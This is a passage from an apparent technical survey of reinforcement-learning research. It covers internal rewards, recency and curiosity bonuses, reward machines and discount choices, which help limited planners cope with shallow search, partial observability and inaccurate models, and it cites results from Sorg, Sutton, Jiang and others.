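| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,928 | 10,312 | 6,259 | 4,967 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 | 77,211 |
| Up'n Down | 127,515 | 103,351 | 109,083 | 144,410 |

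In Breakout, longer paths alone recovered most of the gain, so the planner's main problem was that it did not look far enough ahead. In Asterix, longer paths were the better use of the time.

Two examples show how the bonus can compensate for a shallow search. In Q\*Bert, the player's character hops around a pyramid and can fall off. The fall takes many frames, and the player loses a life only at the end, so a short search may stop before the loss. The network gave the fatal hop a negative bonus and the other actions positive ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, it penalised moves that kept the player on course for an enemy, although the score hadn't changed yet.

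The equal-time comparison leaves out training time, which would be more than three days for a single game at a million decisions of 300 milliseconds each. Guo and colleagues also didn't test a network that estimates leaf values, because designers often don't know the right values. And because their bonus depends on the action, the network may partly have learned which button to press, as a policy does. The experiment shows that a learned bonus can help more than extra search, but not whether a learned value or a learned policy would have done just as well.

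### Short horizons caused by discounting

Discounting can also make an agent short-sighted, even without a search tree. A discount factor of γ gives an effective horizon of about 1/(1−γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps and γ = 0.9 to 10. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) studies agents that learn with discounting but whose designers care about the total undiscounted reward.

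In one example, going left earns 0.5 now and 0.5 on the next step, while going right earns nothing now and 2 on the next step. Right earns more in total, but at γ = 0.25, left is worth 0.625 and right only 0.5, so the agent goes left. It makes this mistake whenever γ is below 1/3.

Tessler and Mannor prove that for any γ above 0, some reward ranks all paths correctly. They divide the original reward at step t by γᵗ, which cancels the discount. At γ = 0.25, the reward of 2 becomes 8, which the agent discounts back to 2. The proof is of little practical use because in a task of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.97, the last rewards would have to be more than ten trillion times their original size.

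The practical method learns an internal reward from the agent's own experience. It takes pairs of stretches of that experience, each up to 100 steps long, and adjusts the reward so that the stretch with the higher objective total also has the higher discounted internal return. Meanwhile, the agent learns to maximise the internal reward.

They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each mean below comes from five training runs.

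| γ | Effective horizon | Objective reward | Learned reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 | 387 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 | 447 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 | 1,588 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 | 1,084 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 2,656 | 3,097 | 441 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 | 215 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 | 3,161 | 41 |
| 1 | Whole episode | 1,474 | 1,331 | −143 |

The gain is largest in the middle of the range, as it was in the foraging world. An agent with the learned reward and a horizon of 33 steps did better than one with the objective reward and a horizon of 50. But there were only five runs, and the results varied a lot. At γ = 0.9, the standard deviation with the learned reward was 510, on a mean of 801.

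At long horizons, the new reward stops helping the robot for a different reason than it stopped helping the bird. The bird acts perfectly at a depth of 8, so a new reward can't improve its behavior. The robot does badly at γ = 1 because the learning algorithm becomes unstable, which the new reward doesn't fix. Othello at a horizon of 32 may be a similar case, in which a longer horizon replaces one limit with another.

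Tessler and Mannor say their method needs no extra experience but much more computing time. They recommend it when short-sightedness is harmful or experience is scarce.

### Tree search with learned values

Most of this work predates the current standard design for tree search, which became prominent with the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes this design in AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero. A neural network estimates the value of a position, which the search uses to evaluate leaves, and assigns each move a probability, which the search uses to decide which moves to simulate. The network learns the probabilities from the search's choices and the values from game results. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same arrangement in MuZero, which also learns its model of the game.

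This design tackles two of UCT's errors without changing the reward. The learned value stands in for the missing future. The learned probabilities reduce the early mistakes through a selection rule called PUCT, which *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) calls the de facto choice across domains. In place of UCT's second term it uses

$$C\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{n(s)}}{1+n(s,a)},$$

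where π(a|s) is the network's probability for the move. After 100 visits to a position, with C = 1, an untried move with a probability of 0.5 gets 5 from this term, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.1. The search therefore spends few simulations on moves the network considers bad. It also stops each simulation at the first new position instead of playing on at random. Sorg's general rewards won by correcting errors that this design partly avoids, so their advantage over leaf values may now be smaller.

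Some recent planners score a path by its intermediate states as well as its final one. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) sums the learned values of all states along an imagined path, giving deeper states less weight. So two paths that end in the same state can have different scores, as they can with a general reward but not with a potential-based one.

Learned values can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) describes a language model that used a value network to search for solutions to school mathematics problems. Even with five candidates per step, the search used several times as much text as a direct answer, and considering ten raised accuracy by only 0.5%. This was partly because inaccurate values kept the search in one mediocre branch. Extra depth can also be wasted when a planner's sampled paths all end up starting with the same action, because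 looking further ahead then can't change the decision. *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) deals with this problem.

Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, turn the network's ignorance into a bonus. Their planner estimates how uncertain each learned reward and value is and passes the uncertainty back up the tree. If the errors are independent, a path that ends T steps ahead has a variance of

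$$\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{2j}\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat R_j]+\gamma^{2T}\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat V_T].$$

The search adds β times the square root of this variance to the path's return. If the rewards are known and the value of a state three steps away has a standard deviation of 1, the bonus at γ = 0.9 is 0.729β. The exploration terms in UCT and PUCT shrink as the planner simulates an action more often, whereas this bonus shrinks only when the agent gains real experience.

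Oren and colleagues tested this on Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at a time, going left or right. The main reward is in the bottom right corner, and every step towards it carries a small penalty. In a 30 × 30 grid, random moves reach the corner roughly once in a billion attempts. Ordinary AlphaZero succeeded only once, in the smallest grid, after its initial random data happened to include the goal. The agents with the bonus solved the task, and the time they needed grew much more slowly than the odds against reaching the corner by random moves.

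Agents that calculated the same kind of bonus without searching learned more slowly than agents that used the tree. With MuZero's learned model, only two of their five runs solved a 40 × 40 grid and none solved a 50 × 50 one. Oren and colleagues also had agents write programs in a language with a single instruction, where only a correct program earns a reward. For the harder of two tasks, the shortest known solution is one of about 16 million sequences of the same length, and AlphaZero found a solution after far fewer attempts with the bonus than without it.

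These agents use the bonus only to gather experience, not during evaluation. It makes up for what the network hasn't learned yet, while the learned value makes up for the shallow search.

Some methods build exploration into the search rather than the reward. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that training a policy to maximise a novelty bonus wastes experience because the bonus keeps changing as the agent learns. It instead uses uncertainty to guide a tree search directly. *DeepSearch* (2025), which trains language models to reason, also puts its bonuses in the search. It ranks unfinished lines of reasoning by value, uncertainty and depth, favouring deeper ones, so that training includes long solutions the model would rarely reach by itself.

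## Experiments with partial observability and limited memory

In the planning-depth experiment, the bird could always see the worm. Sorg and colleagues then ran a version with no limit on planning depth, in which the bird saw only its own location, whether it was hungry, and whether it was standing on the worm. The bird still learned its model by counting, and it treated each observation as the complete state of the world.

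| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with the objective reward | 0.0000086 | 1.7 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Planner with the best internal reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Agent that tracks its beliefs about the worm | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

### Why planning did worse than chance

Suppose the bird finds its first worm on its fifth visit to the end of the top corridor. Its model gives a 1 in 5 chance of a worm each time it steps onto that square, and no chance at the other two ends. But a new worm never appears where the bird ate the last one, so the true chance at the top is zero until the bird eats somewhere else. The bird steps out and back in, finds nothing and lowers its estimate to 1 in 6. After 95 failures the estimate is 1 in 100, which is still higher than its estimate of zero for the other two ends, so the bird tries the top again.

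The bird would have this problem even if it found worms in all three corridors. If its model gives every end the same chance of having a worm, the bird will favor stepping out and back, which takes two moves, over going to the nearest other end, which is five moves away. Sorg reports that the bird did tend to get stuck checking one location over and over. Deeper planning can't help, because the error is in the model. A bird that acts at random doesn't rely on a model, so it eventually wanders into another corridor.

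The objective reward is a weak baseline here because most designers would add occasional random actions, which would break the loop. Random behaviour is a fairer baseline, and the best internal reward beat it by a factor of about 12.

### A reward that works as memory

The best reward found weighted eating at 0.147 and the recency bonus at 0.989. At these weights, an action the bird last took two steps ago earns a bonus of 0.49, and one it last took twenty steps ago earns 0.94. The difference is about three times the reward for a meal, so even if the model predicted a worm on every return to an empty corridor end, the bird would soon leave. Sorg likewise explains that the weight is large because the bonus has to outweigh the model's false predictions of food nearby.

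The bird still eats when it finds a worm. It hasn't recently stood on a worm at that end, so all its actions in that situation have a high bonus, and the small reward for eating can determine which one it takes.

The reward in effect serves as a memory for the planner, which keeps no record of where it has been. The reward function tracks the time since the agent last took each action in each situation and favors neglected actions.

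The recency bonus works as a memory, but an inefficient one. A bird that remembers which ends it has checked since its last meal needs 8.7 steps per worm on average, or 0.115 worms per step, which is the rate the belief-tracking agent achieved. A bird that tours the corridors in a fixed order needs 9 steps, and the bird with the recency bonus needed 13.4. It probably wasted some of the extra steps bumping into walls and trying to eat where there was no worm, since the bonus also rewards those actions if the bird hasn't tried them lately.

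The planner also infers nothing from an empty corridor. If the bird ate its last worm at the top and then finds the middle empty, the new worm must be at the bottom. A belief-tracking agent can plan for this inference before it sets out. The bird with the bonus goes to the bottom only because it hasn't been there for a while. Its model still predicts worms at the other ends. The bonus works because food in this world is most likely to be in places the bird hasn't visited lately. If worms reappeared where the bird had just eaten, the bonus would drive it away from its food.

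### A reward without history fails

In a follow-up, Sorg and colleagues tested whether the reward has to depend on the history. They used their gradient method to adjust the reward during lifetimes of 5,000 steps, in a version of the world where 10% of moves fail. One group of agents had a table with one reward for each pair of current observation and action. The other had rewards based on how long ago the bird had visited each location and taken each action there. The agents with tables did poorly, while the history-based rewards improved performance at every planning depth reported.

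Sorg's Theorem 5.3 shows that such a table can store almost any policy based on the current observation alone, so it failed because no such policy is good here. In the middle square of a corridor, the bird should go right on its way in and left on its way out, but both situations look the same. If it picks a direction by tossing a coin, it turns back before the end on half its trips into a corridor, and half the times it leaves an empty end, it goes straight back.

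The follow-up also showed that a wrong model can hurt or help depending on the reward. When the reward was the objective reward, agents that planned ahead did worse than agents that considered only the next reward, because they chased worms that the model wrongly predicted. With the adjusted history-based reward, planning ahead helped. The model was still right about walls, so agents could use it to plan a route once the reward gave them a sensible destination.

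### Rewards for knowing more

A designer can also reward the agent for what it knows. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, let the reward depend on the agent's belief state b. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe the full state.) One of their rewards is

$$\rho(b)=\log_2|S|+\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s),$$

where |S| is the number of possible states. It is zero when all states are equally likely and highest when the agent is certain.

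An ordinary reward can't do this, because its expected value under a belief is the average of its values over the possible states. If an object is in one of two places and certainty about either place earns 1, then a 50:50 belief also earns 1.

The worm can be in three places. The reward for knowledge is 0 if all three are equally likely, 0.58 if the bird has narrowed them down to two, and 1.58 if it knows where the worm is. After a meal at the top, a planner that tracks beliefs but looks only six steps ahead can't reach any objective reward, because the next meal takes at least seven steps. But checking the middle corridor takes five moves and always reveals where the worm is, so the reward for knowledge leads the planner to go there.

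The same reward could also stop the bird from eating. Each meal gives a reward of 1 but leaves the bird uncertain for at least five steps, which lowers its reward by 1 per step. If we ignore discounting, eating is worthwhile only if the designer multiplies the reward for knowledge by less than 0.2.

Araya-López and colleagues intended these rewards for a different purpose. In tasks such as surveillance, information can be the designer's actual objective, because nobody has decided yet how to use it. They argued that designers often separate gathering information from using it, in reply to the objection that information is always a means to something else. They reported no experiments, but proved that if the reward is a convex function of the belief, so is the value function, which lets designers adapt existing planning algorithms.

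Later researchers have also used belief-dependent rewards to compensate for agents' limits. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) cites work that uses them to shape sparse rewards and guide tree search, and *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) developed tree-search planners for them. These rewards can also favour uncertainty, which *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) describes as useful for covert or privacy-preserving control. But all these methods need an agent that already tracks its beliefs, so they could help an agent that can't plan far ahead but not the bird with limited memory.

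Rewarding new observations is simpler than rewarding knowledge, but the two can favor different behavior. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must choose at the start between inspecting an alarm and playing with a display. If the agent inspects the alarm, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then never changes. Playing makes the display vary, partly at random. With a bonus for rarely seen observations, the best policy can be to play and skip the one informative check.

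### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, gave agents memory in the form of a small automaton, a device with a few states and rules for moving between them. In one of their worlds, pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. A useful machine has four states:

- there is no cookie
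- there is a cookie in one of the two rooms
- the cookie is in the green room
- the cookie is in the blue room

If the agent presses the button and then finds the green room empty, the machine moves to the state for the blue room. The agent's policy receives the machine's state and the current observation, so the agent can act differently in the same hallway depending on what happened earlier.

A reward machine can help an agent without changing its reward. A machine with only one state could give the same reward of 1 for each cookie, but it would store nothing about the past. The improvement comes from giving the policy the machine's state as an extra input, which compensates for the agent's limited memory.

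Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect if its state and the current observation predict what happens next as well as the full history does. They proved that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states, and that the best policy using such a machine is optimal. For the hidden worm, seven states would be enough, one for each set of corridors that might contain it.

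Their program learns the machine from experience. It acts at random for 200,000 steps, then searches for a machine with at most ten states that best narrows down what the agent can observe next. Agents with learned machines became optimal in the cookie world and nearly optimal in a world where a symbol in one room indicates where the agent should go. The competing agents made little progress, although three had neural networks with memory and a fourth saw its last ten observations. The comparison used the competitors' best results but the median result of the agents with machines, which favoured the competitors.

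A person must supply the method with detectors for events such as "the agent ate a cookie". The search can also miss a fact that changes how likely events are without changing which events are possible. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a button that turns off a force pulling the agent away from its goal.

### When to add memory instead

In the worm world, adding memory works better than adding a recency bonus. Seven memory states are enough for optimal behaviour, while the agent with the recency bonus earned about 65% of the optimal reward. Memory is also the only complete remedy when the objective reward itself depends on past events. In *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025), for example, an agent earns a reward for sitting on a sofa only if it has visited the toilet first.

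But exact memory can require a lot of computing resources. If the worm might be in any of k places, there are 2ᵏ − 1 sets of possible places, which is 1,023 for ten places and more than a billion for thirty. A recency bonus needs only one number for each action in each situation. It makes more sense than exact memory when there are too many possibilities to track, or when the designer can't alter the planner. A network can instead learn a compressed summary of its history, and *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) provides tasks for testing such methods.

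*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes an internal reward for agents with limited context and computation that increases with learning progress and includes a penalty for maintaining memory. The penalty would give an agent a reason to discard information that no longer helps it learn, but a badly chosen penalty could make it forget something the designer needs.

### Bonuses for networks with different memories

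An agent may have a good memory but never encounter anything worth remembering. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tests whether a bonus helps, using five kinds of network with memory and one without. One of the bonuses, E3B, rewards the agent for observations unlike those from earlier in the same episode.

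In the first task, the agent must follow an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent can learn from each mistake. In the second task, the agent must look at an object near the start and later use what it saw to choose the correct branch at a fork. Guessing succeeds half the time. The table gives the average success rates over ten training runs.

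| Network | Path, no bonus | Path, with E3B | Fork, no bonus | Fork, with E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

At the fork, the agent has to remember only one fact, and the bonus got the weaker networks to go and look at the object. The drop for Mamba-2 could be due to chance. The path is much harder to remember, so the bonus helped some networks far more than others. In a third task, the agent saw ten symbols on a fixed schedule and had to repeat them in reverse. The bonus made no meaningful difference there, since exploring couldn't reveal anything more.

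Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that exploration and memory are complements rather than substitutes. That seems to contradict the result with the bird, whose bonus did partly substitute for memory. The results probably differ because the two kinds of agent use the bonus at different times. The bird recalculates its bonuses before every action, so its history keeps affecting its actions. The networks use the bonus only to train a policy. Once trained, the network without memory chooses its actions from the current observation alone, so the history in the bonus can't affect those choices.

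Malegaonkar and colleagues also changed the objective reward in the path task. When they rewarded the agent for each step of progress along the path, RetNet succeeded 75% of the time without a bonus and 61% of the time with E3B. When they instead penalized each wrong step slightly, every network's success rate fell to zero, because the agents stopped leaving squares they had learned were safe. Adding E3B raised RetNet's success rate to 55%. These results all come from small grid worlds and a single learning algorithm.

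A reward that an agent can see while it acts may also carry information about things the agent can't observe. In *From Table to Cell* (2026), a language model answers questions about a table while seeing only part of it, and receives a reward for each step based on the whole table. The paper states that if this reward contains information about the table beyond what the model sees, it reduces the model's uncertainty. This is true by definition and doesn't establish how much the model's answers will improve.

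## Experiments with inaccurate models

The bird with the hidden worm had a wrong model because it couldn't see enough of its world. A model can also be wrong because the world has changed since the agent learned it, or because the model rests on a false assumption that more experience won't correct.

### A bonus for noticing change

*Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) tested a design called Dyna in mazes that changed partway through. A Dyna agent learns a model of its world and practises in that model. After every real step, the agents in these tests took ten imaginary steps and updated their value estimates from both. They planned as if an action would keep having the effects it had before.

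One agent also received a bonus of ε√n for each action, where n is the number of steps since it last tried that action in that state. Sutton's bonus keeps growing, whereas the recency bonus in the worm experiments never exceeds 1. With ε = 0.001, Sutton's bonus is 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 10,000. The agent could also imagine actions it had never tried, so the bonus for a distant, untested action could spread back through its plans and lead it across the maze to try that action.

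In one test, a barrier closed the short path to the goal after 1,000 steps and a longer path opened. The agent with the bonus and a matching agent without it both found the new path after about 800 steps. In the other test, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps while the old path stayed open. Only the agent with the bonus found the shortcut.

If a path is blocked, the agent discovers that its model is wrong as soon as it walks into the barrier, and corrects it. If a shortcut opens somewhere else, the agent's experience on the old path still matches its model, so without the bonus it has no reason to look for a better route.

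The agent with the bonus earned slightly less reward before the shortcut opened, and Sutton notes that it would eventually do worse than the agent without the bonus in a world that never changes. He suggests using a second learning process to match ε to how much the world varies. This would amount to an optimal reward problem with a single weight.

### A room the model gets wrong

Sorg and colleagues built a world called Dark Room, in which part of the bird's model stays wrong no matter how long the bird lives. A worm lies in the top or bottom right-hand corner, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears in the other corner. A dark room between these corners covers two squares, one above the other, and the bird's location sensor gives the same reading in both. One move in ten fails and sends the bird in a random direction. The bird's planning depth is unlimited.

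In the model, the bird's next location depends only on its action and its current location reading. That is true everywhere except in the dark room, where it also depends on which of the two squares the bird is in. If the bird has come out at the top and at the bottom equally often, its model gives a 50% chance of coming out at the bottom, even when the bird has just stepped in at the top. Each attempt takes two moves, one in and one out, so the bird expects to get across in about four moves, but it nearly always comes out where it went in. With the objective reward, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side.

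The internal reward for this bird had three parts:

$$R=\beta_O\,\phi_O+\beta_\delta\,\phi_\delta+\beta_n\,\phi_n$$

The first, φ_O, is 1 just after a meal. The last, φ_n, is a count-based bonus that shrinks like 1/(n+1). The middle one, φ_δ, measures model error. For each outcome to which the model gives a probability T̂, the agent keeps a running average μ of its recent errors:

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+0.1\,(\delta-\mu),\qquad \delta=\begin{cases}1-\hat T & \text{if the outcome happened}\\ -\hat T & \text{if it did not.}\end{cases}$$

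The model has separate components for the bird's location, the worm's location and hunger, and φ_δ is the average of μ² over the three.

Ordinary randomness has little effect on this measure because positive and negative errors cancel. If the model correctly gives a coin a 50% chance of heads, the errors are +0.5 and −0.5 equally often, and their average stays near zero. If the model gives 50% to something that happens every time, every error is +0.5 and the average approaches 0.5. In the long run, μ² is about 0.013 for the coin and 0.25 for the faulty prediction. However, the measure can fail to detect a fault. If the bird entered the dark room from the top and the bottom in turn, the errors would cancel and μ² would stay low, as it does for the coin.

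The best weights found were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error (φ_δ) and 0.047 for the count-based bonus. The negative weight penalizes model error. The bonus is included because every model is inaccurate at first, and a bird that only avoided errors might never gather the experience to improve its model.

### The same reward in a second world

Windy World tests a different false assumption. The worm is in one of two places, and a fan on the square between them blows away from the worm. On that square, 95% of moves fail and the wind pushes the bird back. The model assumes that the bird's movement doesn't depend on where the worm is, so it mixes pushes in both directions and predicts that the wind will sometimes carry the bird across. With the objective reward, the bird tried to force its way past the fan, although walking around was quicker.

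Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights in each world separately, then tested each set in the other world. They also tried rounded weights of 0.25, −1 and 0.05 in both worlds. The scores are worms per step, averaged over 200 runs of 200,000 steps.

| Internal reward | Dark Room | Windy World |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
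| Best weights found for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best weights found for Windy World | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the trouble spot | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

In Dark Room, the new reward raised the total from about 2,800 worms per run to 17,900. The exact weights hardly mattered, and rewards from one world worked well in the other. This is probably because the penalty depends on the agent's own errors rather than on particular squares, so it applies wherever the model fails. Sorg calls the transfer a small and preliminary illustration, and the two worlds are similar. Both have the same agent, the model fails in only one or two squares, and the agent can always go around them.

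The penalty does not correct the model. In Dark Room it makes the bird take a detour that an unlimited agent would probably not take, whereas the detour in Windy World is the better route. Sorg expects that an agent that tracked its beliefs about which dark square it was in would walk straight through, but didn't build one. The score of 0.0903 is therefore only a minimum for what an unlimited agent could earn, and we don't know how much of the full gap the penalty closed.

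The bird may also keep avoiding the dark room after the reason for avoiding it is gone. It updates its record of errors there only when it visits. If someone turned on a light, a bird that had learned to stay away would not find out, like Sutton's agent that never noticed the shortcut. By then the count-based bonus would be too small to make the bird return, but a bonus that grows with the time since the last visit eventually would.

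### A model without walls

When a model is wrong in most places, the agent can't just avoid those places. Sorg's planners whose model left out the walls had this problem. If the bird is at the end of the top corridor and the worm is at the end of the middle one, the model predicts that the bird can reach the worm in one step down, but the real route takes five moves.

The planners used the gradient method to learn a table of rewards that cancelled these errors, as Theorem 5.3 allows. Planners of depth 1, 3 and 7 all eventually succeeded, though far more slowly than with a correct model. Deeper planners took longer because each extra step of look-ahead adds false predictions that the reward has to cancel. The planner of depth 1, which doesn't use the model, was the fastest. Sorg had to start the rewards near zero, because planners that began with the objective reward explored so badly that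 they hardly learned.

So a reward can make up for a planner's very inaccurate model, but the designer would do better to drop the model. In Dark Room, the model was worth keeping because it was accurate for most of the environment.

### Coarse value estimates

An agent without a model can have a similar problem with its value estimates. Sorg and colleagues tested this on Acrobot, a standard task in which the agent must swing the tip of a hanging two-part arm above a line by applying force only at the elbow. Two angles and two speeds describe the arm's state, and each can take any value in a range, so no table can list every state. The Q-learning agent divided each quantity into k intervals in 48 overlapping ways and learned one set of estimates for all of them. When k was small, it treated very different positions as the same.

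The objective was to complete 50 swings in as few steps as possible. The internal reward could also depend on h, the height of the tip, which ranges from −1 to 1 with the line at 0.5. The best reward found was about −0.1 + h at every resolution. It helped at every resolution except k = 2, where the estimates were too crude for the agent to use the height. From many starting resolutions, changing the reward improved the score more than changing k did.

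This reward would be risky for a more capable agent. It gives 0.2 per step at a height of 0.3, and this agent doesn't discount future rewards. An agent skilful enough to keep the tip just under the line would get more reward by never finishing.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from compensating for coarse estimates. The score covers the whole learning period, and the objective reward is −1 on every step until the tip crosses the line, so a reward for height may mainly have sped up learning. Sorg and colleagues list the learning algorithm as a second limit of this agent.

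### Why curiosity has the opposite sign

Many curiosity bonuses reward an agent for prediction errors, while the bird in Dark Room loses reward for them. Either a bonus or a penalty can be right, depending on whether experience can remove the error.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) separates uncertainty that comes from a lack of data from randomness that more data can't reduce. A bonus equal to the prediction error rewards both, so the agent in front of the random television can collect it forever. The designer can shrink the bonus over time, but that turns off curiosity everywhere, including where the agent still has a lot to learn.

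Caron and colleagues study bonuses based on information gain, which is the drop in uncertainty about the model's parameters θ after a new observation Y:

$$\mathrm{IG}=H[\,p(\theta\mid D)\,]-H[\,p(\theta\mid Y,D)\,]$$

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and D is the data so far. If every bias of a coin is equally likely at first, the bonus for the first flip is 0.28 bits on average. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the bonus for another flip is about 0.007 bits, although its result is as hard to predict as the first. Caron and colleagues prove that such bonuses shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain about its world.

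But they assume that some setting of the model's parameters matches the true world, and no setting of the bird's model matches the dark room. The error there comes from this mismatch, not from a lack of data or randomness in the world. With more data, the bird would become more certain of the wrong probabilities, so its information gain would also fall towards zero. The bonus would then stop attracting the bird to the room, but it wouldn't keep the bird from planning a route through it.

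| Why the prediction is poor | Size of prediction error | Average of signed errors | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has little experience | Falls with experience | Falls with experience | Falls with experience |
| The outcome is random | Stays high | Stays near zero | Falls towards zero |
| The model can't represent the world | Stays high | Can stay high | Falls towards zero |

The bird's reward has separate terms for the first and last rows. In a new place, the count-based bonus is at its highest and no errors have been recorded, so the bird goes in. If the model improves, the penalty stays small. If the model keeps assigning a 50% probability to something that always happens, the penalty outweighs the bonus after about four tries.

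### A shorter horizon as a repair

A designer can also reduce the harm from an inaccurate model by lowering the agent's discount factor, so that the agent gives less weight to future rewards. This changes the agent's internal goal, which includes the discount factor. Earlier experiments treated heavy discounting as a limit for a new reward to overcome, but it can help when the agent's model is wrong.

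Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 per step forever and another gives 0.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first state's value is 50 higher than the second's, so if a model overestimates an action's chance of leading to the first state rather than the second by ten percentage points, the action's score is too high by about 5. With γ = 0.5, the difference in value is 1 and the score is too high by only 0.05. If the agent has the exact immediate rewards, its scores at this lower γ depend mostly on accurate information.

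Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, describe planning with a lower discount factor γ as a way to avoid overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the data. For a fixed reward, they count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, unless there are ties, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal. The number never falls as γ rises, and for γ close enough to 1 it is usually at least |A| to the power |S| − 2, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. An agent that plans with a model estimated from little data may choose the wrong policy, but only from this set, so a smaller set limits the effect of errors in the model.

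Let γ_eval be the designer's discount factor, γ the agent's, and Π the set of policies that could be optimal at γ. The agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max, and has n observations of each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}}.$$

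The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from the inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. An intermediate γ can therefore be best, and the best value should rise with the amount of data.

The constants in this bound are also too large for practical use. With γ_eval = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, no agent can lose more than 100. For ten states, two actions and δ = 0.1, an agent that plans with the same discount factor of 0.99 would need about 26 million observations of each action in each state before the bound on its loss fell to 10.

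Jiang and colleagues found the predicted pattern in experiments. They generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. The designer's discount factor was 0.99, but the best one for the agent stayed below 0.65 on average and rose with the amount of data. They also ran UCT with an accurate simulator on a standard test problem. The search did best at a medium depth, which increased as they raised the number of simulated paths from 5,000 to 100,000.

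They chose γ without knowing the true world by dividing the data into three parts, planning with two and evaluating the plan on the third. This did almost as well as the best fixed γ at every amount of data. *Theoretically Guaranteed Policy Improvement Distilled from Model-Based Planning* (2023) instead adjusts the horizon during training according to the model's estimated error. On the simulated robot Hopper, the horizon grew from 2 steps to 12 as the model improved.

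### Correcting most where the data are best

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, found a flaw in this repair. They proved that lowering the discount factor from γ to (1−ε)γ leads to the same policy as keeping γ and changing the model, so that every action in every state has a probability ε of sending the agent to a next state drawn from one fixed distribution v. In the changed model,

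$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+(1-\varepsilon)\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\varepsilon\gamma\sum_{s'}v(s')\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The last term adds the same constant to the reward for every state and action, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Without that term, the agent is planning with the lower discount factor.

An agent also mixes a fixed distribution into its estimates when it adds imaginary observations to its data. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 has the same effect as adding one imaginary observation for every ten real ones. An action the agent has seen 1,000 times gets 100 imaginary observations, and an action it has seen ten times gets one. Both estimates move by the same proportion, although the second is far less reliable and needs much more correction.

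If the designer instead adds ten imaginary observations to each action, these make up about 1% of the total for the first action and half for the second. Rathnam and colleagues report that adding a fixed number of imaginary observations worked better than lowering the discount factor across their test environments. They also derived a formula that sets the strength of the correction separately for each action in each state. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to agents without a model. For these agents, lowering the discount factor has the same effect as assuming that all actions are closer in value than the data imply.

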